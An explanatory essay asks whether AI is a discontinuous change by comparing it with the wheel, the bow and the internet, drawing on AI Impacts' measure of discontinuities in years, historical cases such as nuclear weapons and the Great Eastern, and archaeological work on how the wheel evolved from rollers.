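# Comparing AI with the wheel, the bow and the internet: is AI a discontinuous change?

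## The comparison and the question it is meant to answer

People often judge artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with earlier inventions. The common argument is that these inventions made people more capable without causing a sudden break in history. The wheel let people move heavier loads, the bow let them kill game from a distance, writing let them keep records, and the internet let them talk to strangers on other continents. On this view, AI is the next invention in this line and will probably also extend human powers step by step, cause some trouble on the way, and end up as a normal part of life.

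The full list is a composite, and writers who argue this way pick different items from it. Forrester's *AI Is Not An Exception*, a 2017 post from the market research firm, lists the wheel, the printing press, the chainsaw and the word processor, and presents AI as "but another technology in a long list". Madata's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο επίκεντρο*, a Greek article, also starts with the wheel and ends with AI as the newest tool, though its author concedes that "tool" may be too weak a word. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented.

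These writers draw on different kinds of historical evidence. Forrester cites the history of jobs, in which inventions destroyed some occupations and made room for others. The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine false alarms, from Socrates' worry that writing would weaken memory to the fears about social media. Others trace AI's ancestry. Miessler (2026), in *There Is Only One Technology*, argues that AI became inevitable once somebody tied a chipped stone to a stick with plant twine. The historian Ada Palmer, quoted at length in Raven's *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, traces a narrower lineage in which the personal computer, the internet, the cell phone and generative AI are all stages of a single computer revolution. Past false alarms are evidence about how people react to inventions, and ancestry is evidence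 about where inventions come from, but neither is enough to forecast how fast AI will improve or how much it will change without further argument.

### The same history, put to opposite uses

In September 2025, David Moschella set out the gradual view at more length in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank that Robert Atkinson founded. Moschella uses modern examples: electricity, fossil fuels, motorized machinery, telecommunications and computing. Each brought serious problems but, in Moschella's judgment, left people far better off. Digital technology developed steadily for some ninety years, from the binary logic of the 1930s through mainframes and personal computers to the internet and cloud computing, without which AI could not exist. The ideas behind AI are also old. The mathematics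 of neural networks dates from the 1940s and the term "machine learning" from the 1950s. Moschella attributes the recent leap in performance to plentiful training data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing, and denies that it came from any fundamental breakthrough.

Moschella also doubts that AI will match the impact of electricity alone, and expects no single moment at which the world agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, has arrived. The essay concludes that rules should evolve with the technology and that strict global regulation has no good basis. Moschella acknowledges that the argument depends on AI resembling earlier technologies. If AI really were unlike any of them, the good record of the last two hundred years would be "much less reassuring".

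Others use the same inventions to draw the opposite conclusion from Moschella, whose essay argues that AI will probably not match electricity. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, ranked AGI with electricity and fire, above the internet and the mobile phone. He guessed at "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, had already called AI more profound than fire or electricity in 2018, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026).

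Writers have used the internet as a yardstick in even more varied ways. Moschella thinks that merely equaling its effect on society between 1995 and 2020 would be a very high bar for AI. The columnist Parmy Olson recommends it as the best single parallel because people still feel its harms, whereas memories of what the steam engine did to workers have softened with time. Nielsen's *How Big Is AI?* treats it as a useful starting point but not a sufficient comparison, because it ranks AI with stone tools, farming and industry as a fourth great economic revolution. The long view of technology reassures many writers, but it can also be unsettling. Roser (2023), in *Technology over the long run*, surveys the whole history of technology and is struck by how unusual the present is, since for most of the past the technologies that people knew as children were still central to their lives in old age.

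### What current AI is

Most of the AI in this dispute consists of trained models. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers run a program that feeds it enormous quantities of text, images and computer code and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that material well. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks. The model learns to translate a letter or repair software through this training, without anyone writing out the rules for doing so.

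Many people first used such models as chatbots, which answer a question and stop. An agent is the same sort of model run in a loop with tools. It proposes a step, such as opening a website or running some code, receives the result, and proposes the next step, sometimes for hours. Hassabis drew this contrast in a talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). His examples of what agents would do were booking a week's vacation across 20 websites and carrying out a drug-development research program.

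Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the leading models were beginning to automate research and make original discoveries, while people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Developers also use AI to do part of the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Axios added that no company yet had AI that repeatedly built stronger successors with minimal human guidance.

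### Three questions in one

Moschella and Hassabis disagree about several things at once because the comparison with past inventions combines three questions: whether AI's abilities will arrive suddenly, whether its effects on society will be large, and whether it is a new kind of thing.

Judging whether a change is sudden requires a measure. For AI, this is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models with each other and over time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has a benchmark based on the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need to complete them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best result in April 2026 was about an hour and a half, meaning that the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of that length. On May 8,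 METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A discontinuity is progress on a stated measure that arrives far earlier than the past trend would predict, so whether a rise like this counts as one depends on the results that came before it.

Once models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, the benchmark can no longer measure improvement, so Hassabis wants testers to retire such benchmarks and replace them on a regular schedule. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* also quotes the warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

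The size of AI's effects is a separate question. A technology is transformative if it has very large effects on the economy and society, however gradually they arrive. A related idea in economics is the general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in a 1995 paper as having three traits: use across most of the economy, steady improvement over a long period, and a tendency to prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Computing has all three. Nearly every trade uses it, chips kept getting faster and cheaper, and cheap computation made it worthwhile to invent things like online banking. Moschella uses "general-purpose technology" more loosely, for innovations that many industries use and that serve as a platform for social change.

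In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) compared generative AI to a dynamo, because firms in any industry can use it to reorganize their work, and to a microscope, because it may improve the process of invention. If it does improve invention, AI could raise the rate at which new ideas appear as well as the level of output. Rinehart warned that this was not guaranteed, and that the economy has historically taken a long time to absorb technologies of this importance.

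"General-purpose AI" means something different from "general-purpose technology". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the term for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, in a definition that the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces. A model can meet that definition on the day of its release, but to count as a general-purpose technology it must also spread through the economy.

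In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It used a scale on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their broad effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10, which leaves about 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, gave nearly the same answers, while the public expected a smaller effect. These forecasts are opinions about size only, so a panelist could choose level 9 while expecting every step on the way there to be gradual.

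Another question is whether AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, treats AI as a tool and worries that people will come to depend on it too much. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in an interview that AI is an agent, the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Creative Differences' *AI is not just a tool* quotes the interview in order to disagree with him. Nielsen argues that users of every earlier tool, from the stone axe to the steam engine, had to understand how to reach their goal, while users of AI need only say what the goal is.

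An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Electricity had enormous effects, but they took decades to arrive. Writing gave people a memory outside their own heads, which looks like a new kind of thing, but *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) observes that it spread slowly over centuries. Conversely, a program could overtake every human player of some board game in a week without changing the economy.

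Both camps move between the questions, often without saying so. Moschella traces neural networks to the 1940s, which concerns whether AI is new. The doubt that AI will match electricity concerns size, and the prediction that no single moment will mark the arrival of AGI concerns suddenness. A reader could accept the first point and reject the other two. Hassabis's remark about ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed combines a claim about size with one about pace, and the same essay adds a claim about kind, that engineers have found a way "to make sand think".

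### Why the answer matters

Suddenness matters because it affects how much warning a society gets. When a technology's abilities improve steadily, a regulator or a school board can use the trend to predict roughly what is coming, but they can't use it to predict a sudden jump. The time available for adapting also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect that spread to take decades even if the abilities come quickly.

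In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, compares AI with the same inventions that reassure Moschella. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he says that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

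These readings lead to different practical proposals. Moschella expects societies to manage AI's risks as they managed earlier ones, by adjusting rules and practices as problems appear, which works if problems appear slowly enough. Hassabis wants a standards body in place beforehand. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and it could coordinate a slowdown if matters became serious enough. Setting this up would take a lot of effort if AI turns out to behave like the last few technologies, but it would be hard to do quickly if the need became urgent.

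Waiting for better evidence is risky because AI systems gain abilities rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Makrehchi, who thinks AI continues the old pattern in most respects but might break it in extreme cases, suggests watching how society absorbs the technology. If labor markets, education and law adapt within years, the old pattern holds, and if AI overwhelms them within months, it probably does not. But nobody can apply that test until AI's effects on society are under way, so people who must decide earlier have to rely on forecasts and comparisons to the past.

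## What "discontinuous" means and how it is measured

People who ask whether AI is a discontinuous change may mean any of four things. A measured quantity can jump to a new level. It can start growing faster than before. It can rise steadily until it passes a critical point and suddenly makes something possible. Or a new kind of device can take over from an old one. These often happen together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but past inventions show that some of them can happen without the others.

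### Four meanings of one word

Nuclear weapons brought a jump in the level of explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. These figures come from Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), which summarizes several years of work by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. On a chart, a jump in level is a vertical step. Progress may then continue at the old pace, speed up, or stop.

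In a rate change, a quantity continues from its existing level but grows at a new pace for a long time. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by around half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. This faster growth mattered far more than any single jump could have. Grace found no clear jump at the turning point, because the earlier record was too uncertain to show where the old trend would have led.

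Crossing a threshold is harder to recognize, because the underlying progress can be quite smooth. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the ocean liner that held the transatlantic record six years later. It would have beaten the ships only slightly if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Airplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the record. By 1919 they could cover the roughly 1,600 miles of open water, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at some four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped, although as far as Grace can tell, airplanes had been improving step by step.

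A change of kind means that the new thing works on a different principle from the old one. Engineers laid copper cables under the Atlantic until about 1980 and optical fiber after that, replacing electric currents in metal with pulses of light in glass, but total transatlantic capacity grew smoothly throughout. Performance can also jump without a change of kind. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in the First World War, could throw a projectile about 25 miles into the air, more than two centuries ahead of the trend in altitude, but it worked on the same principle as earlier guns.

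Using "discontinuity" only for the jump in level is clearest, because that is the meaning with an agreed measure. The other meanings can have their own names.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress came early. The researchers first choose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton that one person can clean in a day, and collect the best values achieved at different dates. They then decide what sort of curve the record has followed so far. For each new record, they work out how many years of progress it represents at the old rate and subtract the years that actually passed since the previous data point. For a trend that follows a straight line, this comes to:

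discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

In the group's example, a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the measure subtracts the time elapsed from the years of progress made, a sudden jump can count as no discontinuity at all. In a description of its methods, AI Impacts (2019) considers a field that makes no progress for a hundred years and then makes all of the expected progress at once. The field has made a century of progress in a century, so the discontinuity is zero. People living at the time might well be astonished, but somebody who had extrapolated the old trend would have been right about where things stood at the end.

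The researchers calculate the past rate as the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the period. They have already picked a period in which the record looks like a single trend, so they don't fit a line through all the points. They also reconsider the trend at each new data point, using only the record up to then. After several years of surprisingly fast progress, they may decide that a new, faster trend has begun and measure later records against it, so that one lasting acceleration doesn't show up as a long series of jumps.

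A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large. These thresholds don't measure how reliable the underlying trend is, so AI Impacts also judges whether a discontinuity is robust, meaning that the earlier record was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it. When the record is short, noisy or full of gaps, new points will often miss the best-guess line, so a miss isn't very surprising. For example, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but this could simply be because historians know little about earlier gins.

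Nuclear weapons pass this test easily whichever curve is fitted to the earlier history of explosives, though the choice of curve greatly changes the size of the jump. With Grace's rounded figures, the bomb came about three million years ahead of a straight-line trend, and between five and six thousand years ahead of a trend of steady percentage growth. AI Impacts' own estimate is about seven thousand years.

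Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the old rate makes them harder to produce when the trend is fast. If a measure has been growing by 2% a year, a record only 22% above the trend is ten years early. If it has been doubling every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion, which a single invention seems unlikely to deliver. A very fast trend can therefore transform an industry within a few years without producing a discontinuity in this sense, while almost any improvement on a stagnant record will produce a large one. Smoothness alone is not a good reason for comfort, because a smooth trend can also be very fast.

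### Sudden changes and important changes

How suddenly a technology advanced is a separate question from how much it mattered. AI Impacts' case studies include examples of every combination of suddenness and importance, if we use ordinary historical judgment to decide which inventions mattered.

Nuclear weapons were both. They arrived thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power, and they changed how the great powers fight, threaten and negotiate.

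The steamship *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity in ship size but a commercial failure. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it in the 1850s to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, as that trend is usually drawn. But there was never enough demand for the voyage it was built for. The owners put it on the Atlantic route instead, where it could not compete with similar ships, and its cargo holds never filled. A boiler explosion killed six people on the maiden voyage. Later the ship hit a rock, and repairs were difficult because it was too big for any dry dock in the United States. After years of losses its owners sold it, and it was then used to lay telegraph cable.

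Telecommunications, by contrast, improved smoothly but had very large effects. A common measure of a communication line is the amount of information it can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it. From 1840 to 2015, through telegraph wires, telephone cables and optical fiber, the best value of this measure was never as much as ten years ahead of its trend. The internet and much of modern business depend on that growth.

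Progress in computer chess was neither sudden nor transformative. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on the Elo scale, which estimates a player's strength from game results. Between 1984 and 2018, the best rating on its list never jumped by ten or more years of progress at once. The curve is so smooth that a point in 2008 stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. Over the same period, programs overtook the best human players, which changed how people prepare for tournaments but had little effect on the wider economy.

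These four cases show only that neither property guarantees the other, and the two could still tend to occur together. Grace's impression is that the connection is loose. Nuclear weapons were famous and sudden, but penicillin, which is just as famous, produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases it was best known for treating.

### How the measure and the curve affect the answer

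One event can be a huge jump on one measure and a small change on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858. For a message of 140 characters, it was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend, because until then the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship. But a message of 98 words took 16 hours to send, and one longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a very large advance in energy per pound, but Grace found no clear sign that they were a cheaper source of explosive power.

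A small change in the wording of a measure can greatly change the result. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, because builders had barely exceeded the height of the pyramids in four thousand years. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve used for the past trend. In the example with 600 and 800 units, suppose the trend had been growing by a constant percentage, which at 600 units comes to a third of a percent a year. Reaching 800 would then have taken about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be 81 years instead of 95. The difference is modest here, but for the *Great Eastern* the choice of curve changes the answer almost completely.

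No full historical record of the largest ships exists, so AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. These are a reasonable substitute because the record for all ships can never be lower than the record for navy ships, and three years before the *Great Eastern* the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, in which every doubling in size takes the same amount of time.

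The warships' size, however, had followed something closer to a hyperbolic curve than an exponential one. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that 10, and the total never exceeds 80 years, however many doublings follow. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, which for the Royal Navy's ships was in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether one counts its cargo capacity or its weight. Even a far larger ship would have been only slightly earlier, because the curve was due to reach infinity about that long after the *Great Eastern*.

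The hyperbola has a good claim to be the right curve, given the evidence available at the time. The tonnage of the navy's own ships shows eleven discontinuities of ten years or more on the usual linear and exponential trends, and none on a hyperbolic trend. But a hyperbola eventually predicts an infinitely large ship, which no shipyard can build. The curve was bound to fail, and it seems to have failed at about this point. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years, which makes it look like a real outlier. Grace includes it among the large and robust discontinuities, but this requires treating the hyperbola as an implausible continuation of a record that it fitted rather well, so a stricter judge could fairly call the jump moderate.

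A search for discontinuities can miss an invention as celebrated as the printing press. AI Impacts looked at the number of books produced in Western Europe between 600 and 1800, sampled every fifty or hundred years. Production ran ahead of the trend after Johannes Gutenberg's press appeared around 1450, but it had done so by almost as much in nearby centuries. When data points are a century apart, it is not very remarkable for one to be a hundred years ahead of the best guess. Book prices also fell sharply, but a similar drop had occurred not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The press therefore doesn't meet the standard for a robust discontinuity.

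The rate of growth did change. Book production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards. Over two centuries, production increased about 25-fold at the new rate, compared with a little less than fourfold at the old one. A one-off jump equal to a hundred years of growth at the old rate would have put production a little less than one doubling ahead of the old trend. The faster growth created the same lead in about seventy years and then kept adding to it. The lack of a clear jump is therefore almost irrelevant to the long-run effect of printing.

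### The objection from hindsight

Critics of this kind of measurement argue that almost anything can be made to look continuous after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long warned of abrupt progress, makes this point in his debate with Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, but argues that it may not look gradual to people living through it, who don't yet know which measure will matter.

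Some online commenters criticize this research more harshly. They argue that a historian who digs enough can find crude forerunners of nearly any invention, and some quantity that rose smoothly from them to the finished product. By that standard, even the Industrial Revolution was continuous, and so is an epidemic, since the number of cases follows a smooth curve. They would ask instead whether events moved faster than the people in charge could notice, decide and respond. American and European shipyards developed steam warships over several decades, but to the Japanese government, which had none, they appeared suddenly in 1853, when an American squadron steamed into Edo Bay and demanded that the country open its ports.

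Part of this objection has a good answer. AI Impacts looked for jumps, not for measures that would make history appear smooth, and it warns that its cases are heavily skewed towards finding jumps. Its method did find some, including nuclear weapons, so it does not make every change look gradual. The researchers also compare each new point with a trend extrapolated only from earlier data, so later events don't affect that trend.

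Another difficulty is that surprise depends on the observer. Steamships were already familiar in New York when they shocked people in Edo, so a definition based on surprise would classify the same technology differently in each place. Surprise also doesn't always match the size of the jump, since people can foresee a large jump or be surprised by a small one. The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Yet Grace argues that an attentive observer could have seen it coming. Rockets were gaining speed faster than airplanes were, and an unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cover that distance, so the speed record was certain to jump once rockets had the range.

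Still, the reply does not answer the strongest part of the objection, which is that somebody has to choose the measure, and a good one is much easier to choose in hindsight. In 1910, an accurate chart of airplane range would have shown steady improvement, while an equally accurate chart of the fastest way across the Atlantic would have shown no sign of airplanes. Anyone who uses a smooth trend as reassurance about the future therefore needs to give a reason, before the outcome is known, to think that the trend tracks the ability that matters.

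### Which definition suits which purpose

AI Impacts' measure is the best one for judging forecasts, because it shows how badly an extrapolation would have failed. It is also relevant to some fears about AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether one company or country might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or whether a single decision to deploy a system might determine the outcome. Both scenarios arguably require a large discontinuity, since with smooth progress the leader's rivals would usually have something nearly as good. The case for planning around them therefore depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

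A change in the growth rate is usually more informative for estimating long-run effects, as the history of printing suggests. Whether existing laws and habits will carry over to a new technology depends more on whether it is different in kind. A law that assumes a human driver may need rewriting for self-driving cars, even if those cars improved slowly.

People who have to prepare for a technology need to know how quickly it could pass a dangerous threshold compared with how quickly they can act. Continuous progress helps them only if it gives enough warning. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that people often confuse discontinuous progress towards AGI with progress that is fast but continuous. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule and an ability goes from harmless to dangerous in six months, the rule will come too late in either case. Fast but continuous progress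 does at least give some warning, provided that someone is measuring the right quantity.

The expected speed also affects which preparations are worthwhile. Alexander explains that if AI rises past human ability very quickly, whoever builds the first such system will control the process, and solving the technical problems of safety in advance becomes vital. The slower the rise, the more sense it makes to help steer governments and companies through a long series of new technologies.

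## The wheel and the bow as evidence for gradual change

Writers who take the gradual view of AI rarely set it out as a formal argument, but most versions come down to four premises:

1. Each great tool of the past extended an ability that people already had.
2. Each one developed from earlier tools in small steps.
3. Each one spread slowly, so people had time to adjust.
4. AI is a tool of the same kind.

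If all four are true, AI will probably change life gradually too. The last premise is about AI, so the wheel and the bow can only test the other three. Both are popular examples, but they are hard to learn from because nobody left a written account of their invention. Archaeologists have to work from clay models, stone points and the few wooden objects that survived.

The wheel and the bow extended abilities that people already had. A cart carries more than a person can, and an arrow does the work of a thrown stone from farther away. But the same is true of almost any tool if the ability is described broadly enough. The atomic bomb extended the existing ability to kill at a distance, yet it was one of the largest jumps on record, thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power. That a tool extends an existing ability therefore gives no reason to expect gradual change, and the argument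 depends on whether the wheel and the bow developed in small steps and spread slowly.

### Two views of invention

The idea that inventions grow by accumulation became a theory in the 1920s and 1930s. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) explains that a small group of American writers were reacting against the belief that radically new technologies came from men of genius. One of them, the sociologist Seabury Colum Gilfillan, published a general theory of invention and a history of the ship in 1935. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) quotes his view that important inventions evolve like living creatures, "by petty accretions, not by sudden and heroic creation". His main example was the ship. In his account, shipbuilders changed it much more through gradual, sometimes imperceptible alterations than through large new principles.

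The historian George Basalla developed a similar theory in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). In the chapter *Continuity and Discontinuity*, he writes that historians of technology reject, as too simple, the popular belief that lone geniuses such as Thomas Edison and the Wright brothers created modern machines. In Basalla's account, as Dix (2012) explains in *books*, a blog review, people make a great variety of objects, and nearly every new one is a small variation on something that already exists. People make these variations for many reasons, including playfulness. Makers and users then keep some variants and drop others, so the process resembles natural selection.

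Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks that small variations account for only part of technological change. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) quotes the definitions from his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*. Most inventions are microinventions, which improve or adapt existing techniques. A macroinvention contains a radical new idea that, "without a clear precedent, emerges more or less ab nihilo", or out of nothing. Mokyr believes that microinventions respond to prices and markets, while macroinventions depend heavily on luck, so economic incentives have little influence on when they appear.

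Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, tested part of this by scoring the quality of every patent granted in England between 1700 and 1850. The number of minor inventions rose and fell with the economy, but the outstanding ones didn't cluster at any particular time. This fits Mokyr's claim that minor and outstanding inventions arise differently. It doesn't show that the outstanding ones had no precursors, because the scores measure only a patent's importance.

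Basalla and Mokyr may disagree less than they seem to. Whether an invention is "without a clear precedent" is a matter of degree, and a historian who looks hard enough can find some precedent for almost anything. Mokyr counts the printing press as a macroinvention, although Gutenberg could draw on existing presses, ink, paper and metalworking. Whether or not the press was radical, it caused no clear jump in the number of books.

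It is more useful to ask two narrower questions about an invention. Was there a series of intermediate devices, each good enough to be worth building? Did any single step between them greatly improve performance? Both answers could be yes, because a small change in design can cause a large change in performance.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter was famous for the view that economies develop in jumps, yet he told Gilfillan in a 1935 letter that they agreed on nearly everything about the sociology of invention. According to Ballandonne, Schumpeter never explained where they still disagreed, and the disagreement probably came from Schumpeter's emphasis on exceptional individuals. Schumpeter also distinguished invention, which is devising something new, from innovation, which is putting it into use in the economy, and thought that only innovation mattered for economic change. With that distinction,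 someone can accept that inventors work in small steps and still expect their work to disrupt an industry suddenly.

### A possible path from rollers to wheels

Archaeologists have never found the first wheel, as Alex explains in *Archaeologists Have Long Sought — But Never Found — The Very First Wheel*. The oldest known object with wheels may be a ceramic bull from western Ukraine, which AramcoWorld's *Why Reinvent the Wheel?* dates to the early or middle fourth millennium BC. Excavators in and around the Carpathian Mountains have also found more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons. The Boleráz culture, which made them, goes back to at least 3600 BC. The oldest surviving vehicle wheel, from the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia, is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old.

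Simple rotating tools are probably much older than carts. Yashuv and Grosman (2024), in *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies*, studied perforated pebbles from a site in northern Israel. They think people used the pebbles as spindle whorls, weights that help a spindle turn while someone spins thread. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *These Mysterious 12,000-Year-Old Pebbles May Be Early Evidence of Wheel-Like Tools* (2024), the researchers also considered whether the pebbles were beads or fishing weights, and they made working copies from 3D scans. If they are right, people knew about discs turning with a rod some six thousand years before anyone built a cart. The spindle whorl would then be a very distant forerunner of the wheel, though the find doesn't show how people got from a spindle to a vehicle.

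The anthropologist David Anthony thinks the last step to the wheel was a leap. In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, he argues that a rolling cylinder is an easy idea and that the brilliant part was attaching a stable platform to it with an axle. Making a wheel and axle was also hard because it took wide slabs of wood from thick trees and metal tools that could cut closely fitting holes and axles. Copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. On this view, a partly finished wheel and axle is useless, so inventors had nothing to improve gradually.

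*Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) proposes a path to the wheel with useful intermediate stages. Richard Bulliet, a historian, has argued that copper miners in the Carpathians invented the wheel, perhaps as early as 3900 BC. The path starts with free rollers, which are logs laid on the ground under a heavy load. Rollers reduce friction, but the load moves off them as it advances, so somebody has to keep carrying them round to the front, which would have been very awkward in a narrow mine tunnel.

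The researchers propose three innovations. Miners first cut sockets into the underside of an ore container, so that the rollers stayed with it. The rollers now rubbed against the sockets, but the miners could smooth and grease those surfaces, unlike the tunnel floor. Grooves in the rollers kept the grease from rubbing off on the ground. Next, the grooves widened until they joined, leaving a thin middle section with a thick disc at each end. This is a wheelset, a pair of wheels fixed to an axle that turns with them. About 500 years later, somebody made wheels that turned independently of the axle.

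A thin axle makes a cart easier to push because friction acts at the surface of the axle while the ground acts at the rim of the wheel, which has more leverage. When friction is fairly low, the push required is approximately:

push = weight of the load × coefficient of friction × (axle radius ÷ wheel radius)

Suppose a load weighs 200 pounds and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. With a plain roller in a socket, the axle is as thick as the wheels, and the miner has to push with about 60 pounds of force. If the axle is a tenth as thick as the wheels, about 6 pounds is enough. Each time the axle is made thinner, the load gets a little easier to push, so miners could have made progress without having any idea of the final design.

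Alacoque and colleagues tested whether small changes could turn a solid wooden roller into wheels and an axle. They wrote a program that represented half of the roller and the space around it as about 1.1 million tiny cubes. In each round, the program adjusted the amount of wood in the cubes and where the load rested, to find a shape that was both easy to push and stiff. Two grooves appeared and deepened, the middle thinned and the ends grew into discs. After 776 rounds, the program settled on a recognizable pair of wheels and an axle.

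This shows that a continuous path from roller to wheelset exists, but not that anyone followed it. The researchers chose the starting shape and the goal by working backwards from the wheel they wanted to explain. They allowed only shapes that are round about their axis and limited how much the design could change in each round, so the program could not make a sudden leap. The program also covers only one of the three innovations. The load rests on a turning roller from the start, which assumes that somebody had already thought of the sockets, and the wheels never separate from the axle.

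The historical evidence for the path is mixed. The clay mugs have fixed wheelsets, which turn corners badly but would have worked in a straight tunnel. They show no yokes or harnesses, and the sides of some look like basketwork. These features fit a mine cart that people pushed by hand, though a drinking mug may not be reliable evidence of how real vehicles were built. Archaeologists have found no direct evidence that people in the Carpathians used rollers, and grooved rollers remain a popular guess.

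Alacoque and colleagues conclude that the wheel evolved over many centuries, with a few distinct innovations along the way. They reject both the idea of a lone genius and the theory that the wheel developed so gradually over such a wide area that it had no inventor. If miners began with a roller in a socket, they could have built something useful with much cruder carpentry than Anthony has in mind, and the apparent leap would have been several smaller ones. So the premise about small steps is plausible for the wheel, but nobody has established it.

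The wheel's spread fits the gradual view less well. Anthony thinks that people probably invented the wheel only once, and that it then spread across Europe and western Asia so quickly that archaeologists can't tell where it started. The speed may be partly an illusion, because dates uncertain by a century or more can make a slow advance look simultaneous. But dates this imprecise can't show that the wheel spread slowly either.

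### Societies that did without carts

The later history of the wheel shows how much an invention's effect depends on whether a society has a use for it. People in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels. *Wheeled Figurines in the Ancient World* (Sorenson, 1981) dates most of them to between AD 500 and 900, but traces the tradition from before the time of Christ to the Spanish conquest. Sorenson doubts that they were only toys, because people in a large part of southern Mesoamerica apparently had none, though they must have heard of them from traders. People in ancient Mexico knew how to put a body on wheels for at least fifteen hundred years, but archaeologists have found no sign that anyone built a cart.

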